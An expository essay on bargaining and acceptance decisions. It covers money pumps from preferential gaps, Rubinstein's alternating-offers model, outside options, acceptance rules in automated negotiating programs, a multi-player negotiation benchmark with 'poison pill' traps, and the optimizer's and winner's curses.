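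### "Equally good" and "not worse"

So far every outcome has had a number, and two outcomes with the same number are equally good. But a responder might be unable to rank two outcomes, even as equally good. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference by making one option slightly worse. An indifferent responder would then prefer the other option, but a responder with a preferential gap might still have no preference.

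Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates the difference between indifference and a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer the second once the first loses a bill. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album can't decide between them, and probably still can't if choosing the egg also means losing a dollar.

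"Accept if the offer is at least as good" and "accept unless the offer is worse" are the same rule for a responder who can rank all the options. The rules differ when the responder can't rank two options, as with the album, which is neither at least as good as the egg nor worse than it. This problem never arises for the programs of Benac and colleagues, because they reduce each position to one number per player. It may arise for a person weighing money against a family heirloom, or for a program given several goals but no rate of exchange between them.

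### A money pump built from ties

The second rule can lead a responder into a loss through steps that each look harmless. She starts with the egg (A). The album is B, and the egg with a dollar less is A-minus.

1. A trader offers B for A. She doesn't prefer A, so B leaves her no worse off, and she accepts.
2. The trader offers A-minus for B. She doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so she accepts again.
3. She now has A-minus, which is strictly worse than the A she started with.

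Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. If she can't rank the album against the egg even with 100 dollars missing, the trader can repeat the two swaps about 100 times. This fails against someone who is truly indifferent between A and B, because she would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second swap. When preferences have gaps, a series of swaps can leave her worse off even if each one gives her something no worse than what she had. This normally can't happen if each swap gives her something at least as good.

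Gustafsson grants that this pump doesn't force the responder to lose. At the second step, she may just as reasonably keep the album, and the trader will then have swapped an album for an egg, which the trader may not have wanted. A responder who knows both offers in advance should keep the egg (A), because the first swap can leave her with the album (B), which is no better, or with A-minus, which is worse.

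But that same caution makes her vulnerable to a longer scheme, which Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. She starts with the egg and knows that the trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

- pay 1 dollar and keep the egg;
- pay 2 dollars and keep the egg;
- swap the egg for the album;
- swap the egg for the album and pay 1 dollar.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg for free. But she reasons backwards from the last offer, where she can't rank the two outcomes and so might end up with the album minus a dollar. To avoid that, she would take the album at the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus 2 dollars and the album, which she also can't rank, so she might pay the 2 dollars. To avoid that, she pays 1 dollar at the first offer. Gustafsson concludes that a rational person can rank any two outcomes.

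### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley replies with a policy under which the agent never chooses anything strictly worse than an option she has already turned down. In the two-step pump, she may swap the egg for the album, but she then refuses the egg minus a dollar. The policy also defeats the longer scheme. Once she has refused to pay 1 dollar for the egg, she won't pay 2, and once she has refused the album, she won't take the album minus a dollar. She can safely refuse the first offer, because she can only end up with the egg or the album.

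If her strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes her pass up something she prefers to what she has. Suppose she has swapped A for B, and the policy now forbids C because C is worse than A. If she preferred C to B, then by transitivity she would also prefer A to B, and she would not have swapped A for B in the first place.

Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. When the agent is choosing between the album and the egg minus a dollar, the egg without the dollar loss is no longer available, and he treats having passed it up as a sunk cost. He holds that only the options still open should guide a rational choice. The case for that principle seems weaker for a program than for an ideally rational person. Thornley is asking what advanced artificial agents will do, and a designer can give an agent a record of the options it has refused. Checking the record takes little computation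 and prevents a sure loss.

A simpler defense is to swap only for something strictly better. This blocks both pumps, but it can make her miss out on money. If the trader would give her the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, she refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) offers theorems to show that agents with gaps in their preferences need not follow plans that are worse according to those preferences. In the discussion of the post, John Wentworth objected that such an agent in effect picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had no gaps. Petersen replied that one choice does not reveal a ranking. An agent offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar or the album may take the album today and the egg plus a dollar tomorrow.

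Under Thornley's policy, a responder with gaps in her preferences has to compare an offer with everything she has already turned down, as well as with what she now holds. She should therefore refuse the trader's second offer, even though it leaves her no worse off than the album does.

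## What the responder could get by refusing

In the 10-dollar game, a refusal ends the bargaining with no payoff, so the responder compares each offer with 0. After most real refusals, she may still receive a better offer, make one herself or find another partner. The value of refusing is the payoff she can expect from these possibilities. An offer can improve on her present payoff and still be worth much less than refusing. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) uses this baseline in a model of countries that form and dissolve binding agreements. A country signs only if it expects to do at least as well as it would under continued negotiation, because refusing does not commit it to the status quo.

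### One more round

Suppose a proposer and a responder can divide 100 dollars, and the proposer makes the first offer. If the responder refuses, the sum shrinks to 80 dollars and she makes the last offer. If the proposer refuses that offer, both get nothing.

1. In the second round he faces an ultimatum. In the standard solution he accepts anything, so she keeps all 80.
2. In the first round, refusing is therefore worth 80 to her, and she turns down anything less.
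3. His best offer is 80, which leaves him 20.

The responder has nothing when the first offer arrives, so accepting an offer of 50 would leave her 50 dollars better off than she is now, but 30 dollars worse off than refusing. At the equilibrium offer of 80, she gains nothing by accepting rather than refusing. The proposer takes the whole gain from agreement, as in the ultimatum game, but here that gain is only the 20 dollars that a delay would destroy.

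The responder's share depends heavily on who makes the last offer. If the players take turns proposing and the sum keeps shrinking by a fifth each round, he makes the last offer in a three-round game, and her share of the first offer drops to 16. With four rounds it rises to 67.20, and with five it falls to 26.24. Each added round changes a responder's share from r to 0.8 × (100 − r), because refusing makes her the proposer in the shorter game, with a fifth less to divide. The swings get smaller as the game gets longer, and her share settles at about 44.

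### Bargaining with no last round

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, let the players alternate offers forever. Let δ be the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it arrives one round later, and let x be the share that goes to whoever is proposing. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx to her now. The proposer therefore offers δx and keeps 1 − δx. Every round looks the same, so x = 1 − δx, which gives

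proposer's share = 1/(1 + δ), responder's share = δ/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9 the responder gets 0.9/1.9, or about 47 percent, and at δ = 0.5 she gets a third. At δ = 0 later payoffs are worthless, so she gains nothing by refusing and the game is an ultimatum again.

According to Heitzig, δ depends on how impatient the players are, how long a round lasts, and how likely the talks are to collapse before the next one. Two programs that can exchange offers every second lose almost nothing by waiting, so δ is close to 1 and the predicted split is close to equal. But if each refusal carries a 10 percent risk of ending the talks, δ is at most 0.9, however fast the programs are.

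If the players differ in patience, the first proposer gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is his discount factor and δ₂ is the responder's. With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, she gets 29 percent. If they swap discount factors, she gets 64 percent. In another version of Rubinstein's model, each player pays a fixed cost per round. If waiting costs him 1 dollar and her 2, he gets all 100 dollars. If it costs him 2 and her 1, he gets 1 dollar and she gets 99. The right to make a counteroffer can therefore be worth nothing to her or nearly the full amount, depending on whose waiting cost is lower, even if the difference is only 1 dollar.

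People only partly follow this logic. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A model in which players gradually adjust to their recent experience fitted the results well once it included a bias toward refusing unequal offers.

### Outside options

A responder can also refuse by leaving the negotiation. A party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, is what it can get if the talks fail. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) screened language models for a negotiation contest partly on a case called Site Purchase, in which no possible deal would have left both sides better off than their alternatives. To pass the screening, a model had to walk away reliably.

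An outside option changes the predicted split only if it is worth more than the responder would get by staying. Suppose two equally patient players would divide 100 dollars evenly, and the responder could leave and get 30 elsewhere. She would get 50 by staying, so her threat to leave is not credible, and the prediction is still 50. If she could get 60 elsewhere, the prediction rises to 60, just enough to keep her from leaving. Treating the outside option as a disagreement payoff and splitting the remainder evenly would instead give her 65 (30 plus half of 70) in the first case and 80 (60 plus half of 40) in the second.

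Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested these two predictions against each other. The strategic prediction performed well in comparison. It holds that an outside option has no effect unless the bargainer would take it, and that when the option does matter, the responder gets exactly what it is worth. So even when the responder is free to make counteroffers, the normal outcome can be a deal that is no better for her than walking away.

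The prediction is less firm when the outside option is another negotiation. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study one seller and two buyers who value the good at h and l, with h the larger. With very patient players, the principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is higher. In the used car example, the car is worth 5,000 dollars to its seller and 8,000 to the first buyer. If a second buyer values it at 7,000, h and l correspond to gains from trade of 3,000 and 2,000, and the predicted price is 7,000. But Abreu and Manea find that subgame-perfect equilibria can support any gain for the seller from h/2 to h, or a price anywhere from 6,500 to 8,000. To calculate what refusing an offer of 7,000 is worth, the seller therefore needs to know which equilibrium she and the buyers are playing, as well as the buyers' valuations.

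Events during the delay can have the same effect. In Rubinstein's model, nothing happens between offers. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the players play another game in each round without a deal, much as a firm and a union choose how to treat each other while they have no contract. With patient players, this can produce several equilibria, some with long delays, even though everyone is rational and fully informed.

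Refusing is worth 47 percent to Rubinstein's responder only if the proposer stays to hear her counteroffer. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compares markets in which only the responder can leave after a refusal with markets in which the proposer can leave too. In the second kind, the threat to delay is in theory effectively empty, so the first proposer should get much more. Sloof's experiment confirmed the predictions after allowing for a significant fraction of subjects who disliked inequality.

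### When nobody knows the next offer

Rubinstein's players know each other's preferences and agree at once. Programs usually have to decide without that information. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, two programs exchange offers on several issues, each is given only its own preferences, and both get 0 if time runs out.

*Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) found that the most common acceptance rule in negotiating programs is to accept an offer if it is worth at least as much as the counteroffer the program is about to send. A program that refused such an offer would do no better even if the other side accepted its counteroffer immediately. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025), which covers contracts for cloud computing, describes a version that requires the offer to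 be strictly better. When the offer and the counteroffer are worth the same, a program using this version sends its counteroffer anyway and risks losing the deal for no gain.

Baarslag and colleagues tested 102 acceptance rules. They put each one into three strong programs from the 2010 competition, replacing the programs' own acceptance rules, and had the programs negotiate with each of the seven entrants in four scenarios, playing both sides. The opponents could not accept, so the result depended only on the rule under test. Each rule went through 2,520 negotiations, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

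| Rule for accepting | Share of talks ending in a deal | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Offer is worth at least 0.9 | 36% | 0.343 |
| Offer is worth at least 0.55 | 92% | 0.619 |
| 95% of the time is gone | 100% | 0.648 |
| Offer is worth at least as much as own next offer | 81% | 0.683 |
| The same, or 98% of the time is gone and the offer is as good as any recent one | 100% | 0.762 |

The 0.9 threshold produced deals worth 0.952 on average, but so few that it came last in this list. The next-offer rule failed in about a fifth of the negotiations because it doesn't account for the time left. A program whose next demand is 0.9 will turn down 0.8 even in the last second, when refusing is worth almost nothing. The best rule corrects this near the deadline by comparing the current offer with those received over a preceding period as long as the time remaining. With four seconds left, it uses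 the offers from the previous four seconds as a rough estimate of what refusing might still bring.

Baarslag and Hindriks (2013) calculate the value of refusal directly in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*. They treat incoming offers as random draws, because an opponent that doesn't know a program's preferences can't tailor its offers well to them. In the 2011 competition, only a quarter of moves gave the other side a better offer than the previous one.

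Let vⱼ be the value of refusing when j more offers will arrive, and suppose each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1.

- With no offers left, refusing is worth 0, so v₀ = 0 and the program should accept anything. The rule-based program in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* likewise accepts any offer above its hard floor on its last turn.
- With one left, the program will accept whatever comes, which is worth 0.5 on average, so v₁ = 0.5.
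- With two left, the next offer beats 0.5 half the time and is then worth 0.75 on average. Otherwise the program refuses again, which is worth 0.5. So v₂ = ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625.

In general vⱼ = ½ + ½vⱼ₋₁², which gives 0.861 with ten offers left and 0.981 with a hundred. An offer of 0.7 is therefore worth accepting with two offers to come but not with ten. The calculation assumes that the program cannot return to an offer it has refused and that waiting is free. A cost for each further offer would reduce the value of refusing.

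In tests against an opponent that proposed random divisions of a pie, this rule earned 86 percent of the pie over 10 rounds and 98 percent over 100, as predicted, and beat every competition program. Its changing threshold has the largest advantage over the best fixed threshold when few rounds remain. It earns 62.5 percent compared with 59.3 percent when there are two offers in total, and 98.1 percent compared with 96.9 percent when there are a hundred.

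Opponents that change their offers over time are harder to handle, because the program has to predict how far they will concede. One method based its forecast on the best offer in each stretch of the negotiation. It overestimated future concessions, so the program held out for too much. A cruder forecast, which treated all offers between 0 and the predicted maximum as equally likely, did better than every other method that lacked advance knowledge of the offers.

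The opponents in these tests never accepted the program's offers or reacted to them, but real opponents do react. The simulated buyers and sellers in *TERMS-Bench* never accept a price worse than their limit, and accept a better one only with some probability. For some types, that probability falls if the other side has recently conceded quickly. This makes sense if quick concessions signal that better offers are coming.

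### The poison pill

The players in Benac and colleagues' negotiation game know each other's preferences, but the value of refusing is still easy to get wrong. Benac and colleagues can add a trap to their generated games that they call a poison pill. It consists of two goals:

- The bait needs one commitment from each player and is worth 30 to both.
- The poison needs one commitment from the partner alone. It is worth 10 to the proposer and −25 to the partner.

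The proposer offers both at once. It would get 40, and the partner would get 30 − 25 = 5, which is better than the partner's present payoff of 0. But the bait would benefit the proposer even without the poison, so the partner may be able to get the bait alone later, for a payoff of 30. If the chance of that is p and refusing otherwise brings nothing, refusing is worth 30p, which is more than 5 whenever p is above one in six. If the same bundle will still be available later, the partner loses nothing by refusing, so any chance of a better deal is enough reason to refuse.

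Benac and colleagues treat accepting the bundle as a mistake because both players want the bait. With only two players, however, accepting is a mistake only if the partner proposes last. The partner will then propose the bait alone, and the other player will accept because 30 is better than 0, so refusing the bundle is worth 30 to the partner. If the other player proposes last, it will propose the bundle again, and the partner will accept because 5 is better than 0. The partner can't prevent this by proposing the bait alone one turn earlier, because the other player would refuse and wait for its 40. Refusing the bundle is then worth 5, the same as accepting it.

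### Three guesses about the future

Benac and colleagues test three value estimates for games too large for the exact solver. Let G be the value a player places on a goal, and let S be how far existing commitments satisfy it, from 0 to 1. Let R(C) be the payoff the player would get if the game ended now, the sum of S × G over all goals.

- **Myopic:** V(C) = R(C). The player assumes that nothing more will happen.
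- **Upper:** V(C) = R(C) + the sum of (1 − S) × G over the goals it likes. The player assumes that it will eventually get everything it wants.
- **Lower:** V(C) = R(C) + the sum of (1 − S) × G over the credible threats. These are goals that the player dislikes and that no other player with a commitment still to make toward them dislikes. The player assumes that the others will complete them.

The program accepts a deal if the estimate does not fall. For the poison-pill bundle, the three estimates give the partner these values:

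| Estimate | Before the deal | After the deal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0 | 5 | Accept |
| Upper | 30 | 5 | Refuse |
| Lower | −25 | 5 | Accept |

The upper estimate counts the bait as already won, so the deal appears to add only the poison. The lower estimate counts the poison as already suffered, so the deal appears to add only the bait. No other player has anything to contribute to the poison, so none can object to it, and the formula counts it as a credible threat even though only the partner can carry it out. Because the partner's estimate already includes the loss of 25, the partner appears to gain 30 from the deal. It would even accept the poison on its own and lose 25, because its estimate is −25 before and after, which makes the choice look like a tie.

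None of the formulas includes the number of turns left. On the last turn, the myopic estimate is correct because nothing happens afterward. A responder using the upper estimate would still refuse the bundle then, giving up 5 for a 30 it can no longer get.

### What the benchmark found

The generated games had 10 players and 15 goals. Benac and colleagues varied five properties: whether the players' interests were mostly aligned (cooperative) or often opposed (adversarial), the share of goals that were all-or-nothing, the number of commitments a goal needed, how closely the players' preferences were related, and the range of values. The values ran from −20 to 20 in balanced games, −8 to 30 in mostly positive games and −30 to 8 in mostly negative games, with or without a poison pill. There were 50 random games for each of the 128 combinations, or 6,400 games of each size.

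In the small games, players had only one or two commitments each, so the exact solver could compute the correct answer. Error was the difference between a player's final payoff and its payoff under exact play, summed over all players. The myopic estimate had the lowest error in balanced games, the upper estimate in mostly negative games, and the lower estimate in mostly positive games. Balanced games were the hardest overall, and errors generally grew with the share of all-or-nothing goals.

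No exact answer was available for the large games, which had five commitments per player, so Benac and colleagues compared the players' total payoff with what it would be if each player chose its commitments without negotiating.

| Type of game | Myopic | Upper | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, balanced | +14.5 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Adversarial, mostly negative | +5.7 | +12.4 | −185.8 |
| Adversarial, mostly negative, with poison pill | −12.8 | +11.6 | −196.6 |
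| Adversarial, mostly positive | +46.9 | −260.5 | +53.7 |
| Cooperative, balanced | +9.1 | −49.5 | −13.5 |
| Cooperative, mostly negative | +4.4 | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Cooperative, mostly negative, with poison pill | −4.0 | +2.5 | −24.7 |
| Cooperative, mostly positive | +3.1 | −252.6 | −3.9 |

Every program here used the same acceptance rule, and in more than half of these cases the players would have done better not to negotiate. The rule guarantees only that an estimate doesn't fall. Each estimate is in effect a guess about what would happen after a refusal, and the losses are largest where that guess is most wrong.

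In mostly negative games, the responder has little to gain from a deal and much to lose, so the frequent refusals that the upper estimate leads to give up little and are often right. The lower estimate does terribly in the adversarial versions because it treats many harmful goals as inevitable, so a deal that completes one appears to do no extra harm. It loses far less in the cooperative versions, probably because the players there tend to dislike the same goals. A goal that the other contributors also dislike is not a credible threat, so the estimate still counts the harm from completing it.

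In mostly positive games, the upper estimate fails because it gives players no reason to make commitments toward the goals they like, so those goals may never be achieved. In the adversarial games, the average loss was 4.6 when every goal was linear but 567 when half were all-or-nothing, probably because a single missing commitment makes an all-or-nothing goal worthless. Benac and colleagues' claim that the choice of estimate matters less when interests are aligned holds for the myopic and lower estimates, but not for the upper estimate, which lost about as much in the cooperative games as in the adversarial ones.

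The myopic estimate never did disastrously, and it was the only one to produce gains in balanced games, where later deals may be good or bad and the other two estimates are often wrong. The poison pill exploits its weakness, and adding the pill turned its gain of 5.7 into a loss of 12.8.

Benac and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 turn position papers from a climate negotiation exercise into games with 22 players, 45 goals and about 200 rounds. The goals were mostly positive and linear, with many conflicts of interest. Over five games, the lower estimate gained 26.6 and the myopic estimate 18.9, while the upper estimate lost 82.7. This fits the pattern in the generated games. But the standard errors of the first two figures are 9.8 and 7.6, so their order could easily be chance. The five games also appear to be versions of a single exercise.

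Finally, two learning methods used no hand-written estimate. PPO repeatedly adjusts a program's choices toward those that led to higher payoffs. RFE first explores the game without regard to reward, then plans from the recorded play. On balanced adversarial games, PPO lost 46.0 and RFE lost 44.7 compared with not negotiating, while the myopic estimate gained 7.6. These results are weak evidence about learning in general, because PPO trained on only 250 plays of ten games and RFE on 100, payoffs arrived only at the end of each play, and training took just an hour or two on one consumer graphics card.

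### How other players' deals change the baseline

Even with perfect values, the acceptance constraint protects a player only when it is the partner. Suppose player C can expect a final payoff of 5. Players A and B then make an unexpected deal that completes a goal C values at −8, which leaves C with −3. Next turn, A offers C a deal that would raise this to −2. C should accept, since refusing leaves it with −3. C is then 7 below where it started, though it never accepted a deal that made it worse off. The benchmark adds up all ten players' payoffs, so a gain in the total can hide losses like this.

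A deal can also hurt C by removing its alternatives, even if the deal doesn't affect any goal that C cares about. Suppose C could refuse A and get 6 from a deal with B. If A approaches C first, it has to offer at least 6. If A first makes a deal with B that uses up the commitment B would have traded to C, C's value of refusal might fall to 2, and A then needs to offer only 2. B can't undo its deal with A if C later offers it something better. A program that searches over the order of its partners, as this one does, can find such a sequence without any rule for weakening C. If C had foreseen the deal between A and B, its value of refusal would have been low from the start, and it would not have seen its baseline drop.

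The same problem arises in Heitzig's model, where players can cancel agreements and share the gains from each new one. The members of a new agreement measure its gains against the situation just before they sign, including any smaller agreements already in force. The order of signing therefore affects who gets what. When carbon markets are being linked, a large seller of emission permits may do better in a market that excludes a competitor than in a global one. It would then refuse a global agreement whose terms ignored its current advantage, even though some global agreement would be better for the group.

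Heitzig first found a four-player example in which two pairs formed and dissolved agreements in turn, and the players never signed one that covered everyone. Each player preferred some full agreement to this cycle, but whoever was doing well at the time refused to sign on the terms available. That example relied on a weaker test of when a move is worth making. Under the present test, no cycle can follow a fixed schedule, though Heitzig leaves open whether the players could cycle at random.

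One way to protect third parties is to apply the acceptance constraint to every player instead of just the partner. In a ten-player game, this gives each player a veto over deals between any two others. A deal worth 10 each to A and B would then fail if it left C worse off by 1, unless A and B could compensate C.

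## Offers whose worth is uncertain

A responder who knows exactly what she would get by refusing can still lose by accepting an offer if she misjudges its worth. If her misjudgments are random, they should cancel out over many deals, but they don't when the proposer searches through many possible deals for one she will accept.

### A search through ten bad deals

Suppose a proposer can choose among ten deals, each of which would leave the responder worse off by 1. The responder estimates the value of each deal with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and accepts any deal with an estimate of at least 0. A deal passes if the error is at least 1, or half a standard deviation, which happens 31 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is 0.6915¹⁰, or 2.5 percent, so the proposer finds at least one that passes 97.5 percent of the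 time. The responder's average estimate for the deals that pass is 1.28, although each is worth −1.

A responder who knew that all ten deals were bad would refuse them all. But suppose that five are worth −1 to her and the other five are worth 1. Each good deal passes her test 69 percent of the time, and each bad one 31 percent. If the proposer put forward deals at random, she would gain about 0.4 on average from each one she accepted. But deals that harm the responder are often better for the proposer. If he prefers the five bad deals, at least one of them passes 84 percent of the time, and she loses about 0.7 on average with the same test and the same error rates.

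### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe a similar problem for someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. The average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for thirty options.

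*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the curse. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages at least zero.

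The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. With three options, the average overestimate is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

An auction has the same effect on the winner. In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson had business students bid for jars of coins and other objects worth 8 dollars each. The students' average estimate was 5.13 dollars, but the average winning bid was 10.01 dollars. Winners overpaid by more when an object's value was more uncertain and when there were more bidders.

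A responder in an ultimatum game accepts any offer whose estimated value clears her threshold, so she tends to overvalue the offers she accepts. Marks (2013) calls this the satisficer's curse. The proposer faces the optimizer's curse. The program of Benac and colleagues picks the deal with the highest estimated value for itself, so random errors in its estimates will tend to make it overvalue that deal.

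### How large a safety margin

The responder can protect herself by accepting only deals that appear to beat her baseline by some margin m. Suppose the proposer knows both her estimates and the true values, and has ten deals that all create the same total gain. He can attach a payment to each deal, and sets it so that her estimated gain is exactly m. Her true gain is then m minus the amount by which she overestimates the deal. Because the total gain is fixed, he does best by offering the deal she overestimates most. That overestimate averages 1.54 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 2, this is 3.08, so she needs a margin of 3.08 to break even on average.

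| Deals searched | Average largest error, in standard deviations | Margin if the standard deviation is 1 | Margin if it is 2 | Margin if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 6.16 |
| 30 | about 2 | about 2 | about 4 | about 8 |

The margin grows in proportion to the error but much more slowly with the number of deals. Going from ten deals to thirty raises it by about a third.

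These margins assume independent errors. In the ten-deal example, if the responder made the same error about every deal, the chance that a bad deal passes would fall from 97.5 percent to 31 percent. When two players each have five open commitments, the 256 possible deals share many of the same commitments, so they involve far fewer than 256 independent errors.

Such a margin also doesn't correct systematic bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) distinguishes this bias, which can come from overoptimism or deliberate misrepresentation, from selection bias. The three value estimates that Benac and colleagues tested have systematic biases, such as counting a harmful goal as already achieved. It is better for a program to fix such a bias than to add a margin for it.

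A margin also makes the responder refuse some good deals. With a margin of 3.08, she refuses a deal truly worth 3 slightly more than half the time. Smith and Winkler recommend the more discriminating remedy of combining each estimate with what one knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of deals average −1 with a standard deviation of 2, and her errors also have a standard deviation of 2. She should then give equal weight to her estimate and to the average of −1, which revises an estimate of 3 down to 1. She should accept only if the revised estimate is at least 0, which requires an original estimate of at least 1. If the standard deviation of her errors is 4, her estimate gets a weight of only one fifth, and the cutoff for the original estimate rises to 4.

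This cutoff doesn't depend on how many deals the proposer searched, as long as he knows no more than she does about what they are worth to her. If he knows more, his choice of this deal is further evidence of its worth to her, and she has to take it into account.

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the probabilities. He instead asks how wrong an estimate could be before the result falls below what one requires. If a deal appears to beat the baseline by 4 and errors are typically about 2, the estimate can be off by twice the typical error before the responder does worse than the baseline. An offer that appears to match the baseline exactly leaves no room for error, so any unfavorable error turns it into a loss. This gives a responder with noisy estimates a good reason to refuse apparent ties.

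### What an offer reveals

*The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) studies a problem called "Acquiring a Company". A target company is worth v dollars a share under its present management and would be worth 1.5v to the acquirer, where v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the target knows v. The acquirer makes one offer, and the target accepts if the price is at least v.

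If the target accepts a bid of 60, the acquirer loses 15 on average. The target accepts only if v, the company's worth to the target, is at most 60. Such companies are worth 30 on average to the target and 45 to the acquirer. An acquirer who instead used the averages for all companies, 50 to the target and 75 to the acquirer, would wrongly expect to earn 15. Any positive bid B loses money on average, because the companies it attracts are worth an average of only 0.75B to the acquirer. The best bid is therefore 0, even though a sale at the right price would always benefit both sides.

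Most people bid too much in this problem. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reports that over 90 percent of subjects made a positive bid, and most bid between 50 and 75, whether or not they were playing for money. In another study it describes, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw the true value after each one. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) removed the other player from the problem, and the mistake persisted. This suggests that the difficulty lies at least partly in the reasoning, and not just in predicting another person.

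*The Archer in the Mist* (Cosma and Panaccione, 2026) reports a recent version in which 188 buyers bid for a company over 30 rounds against human sellers. The company was worth v to the buyer and qv to the seller, and the buyer knew the fraction q but not v. If a seller accepts a price p, the company is worth at most p/q to the buyer, and p/(2q) on average. That average exceeds p only if q is below one half, so the buyer should bid high in that case and nothing when q is above one half. Average bids instead rose steadily with q, and were mostly too low when buying was profitable and too high when it wasn't. Buyers seemed to react to the last round. They kept or raised their bid 69 percent of the time after a refusal, and kept or lowered it 63 percent of the time after an acceptance.

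Samuelson and Bazerman also reversed the roles from the results above, so that the informed target named a price and the uninformed acquirer accepted or refused it. Suppose the acquirer accepts any price up to a limit T, and the target knows this. Every target with v below T will ask for exactly T, and the others won't sell. She therefore buys the same companies at the same price as if she had bid T herself. With a limit of 60, she appears to gain 15 per purchase on average but actually loses 15.

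Samuelson and Bazerman's three versions of the problem show how much the answer depends on the details:

| Value to the target (v) | Value to the acquirer | Acquirer's average value over all targets | Highest limit at which she breaks even | Most profitable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 60, equally likely | 30 or 130 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 0 to 100 | v + 30 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.5v | 75 | 0 | 0 |

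The most profitable limits are the same as the best bids. In the top row, both kinds of company sell at a limit of 80, so the average value of 80 is the right figure to use. In the other two rows, the companies that would sell are worse than average, and a responder who relies on the overall average accepts prices that lose her money. She should instead estimate the deal's average value in the cases where this proposer would want to make it.

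Real proposers may not exploit their information fully, and the informed sellers in Samuelson and Bazerman's experiments did not. A responder who has no idea how likely the various possibilities are could choose the rule that minimizes her worst-case regret. Guo and Shmaya (2023) derive such a rule in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* for a principal who sees only the projects that an agent chooses to propose. If v becomes public later, it may be best to make the price depend on it. At a price of 1.25v, both sides gain 0.25v and the acquirer doesn't need to guess v.

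### When the proposer does not know the threshold

The proposer may be uncertain too. Suppose he is dividing 100 dollars with a responder whose acceptance threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. An offer of x, up to 50, has an x/50 chance of acceptance, so he earns on average

(100 − x) × x/50.

The proposer's expected payoff is 37.50 if he offers 25, 48 if he offers 40 and 50 if he offers 50. Its slope at an offer of x is (100 − 2x)/50, which is positive until x reaches 50. Offering more than 50 gains him nothing, because the responder is already certain to accept 50. His best offer is therefore half the money, even if he cares only about his own payoff.

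Suppose a proposer is splitting $100 with a responder whose lowest acceptable offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $50. Raising the offer by a dollar costs the proposer a dollar if the responder would have accepted anyway, but earns the proposer its whole remaining share if the increase turns a refusal into an acceptance. At an offer of $40, another dollar costs the proposer about $0.80 on average and gains it about $1.20. If the responder's threshold instead ranges from $0 to $30, the proposer does best to offer $30 and keep $70. If it ranges from $0 to $100, the best offer is $50, which the responder refuses half the time. An equal offer is therefore weak evidence of generosity, since fear of refusal can also lead a proposer to make one.

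### Protection before and after the facts come out

*Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck, 2015) studies offers of this kind between two parties when only one of them depends on what the other does. After a disaster, for example, a phone company may need the electricity company to repair certain power lines first. Suppose the electricity company's preferred order of repairs is worth 100 to it and nothing to the phone company. The phone company's preferred order is worth 100 to the phone company and between 0 and 100 to the electricity company, and only the electricity company knows the exact figure.

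The phone company makes a single offer of c dollars for its preferred order. The electricity company accepts if c plus its private figure is at least 100, which happens with probability c/100. The phone company earns c/100 × (100 − c) on average. This is highest when c is 50, so it offers 50, and the electricity company accepts half the time. When it accepts, its private figure averages 75, so the two companies' total averages 175. The total is 100 when it refuses, so the overall average is 137.50. The formula that Abeliuk and colleagues give for this example yields only 125 because it uses the private figure's overall average of 50 even when the electricity company accepts. Bidding 60 for the company involves much the same mistake.

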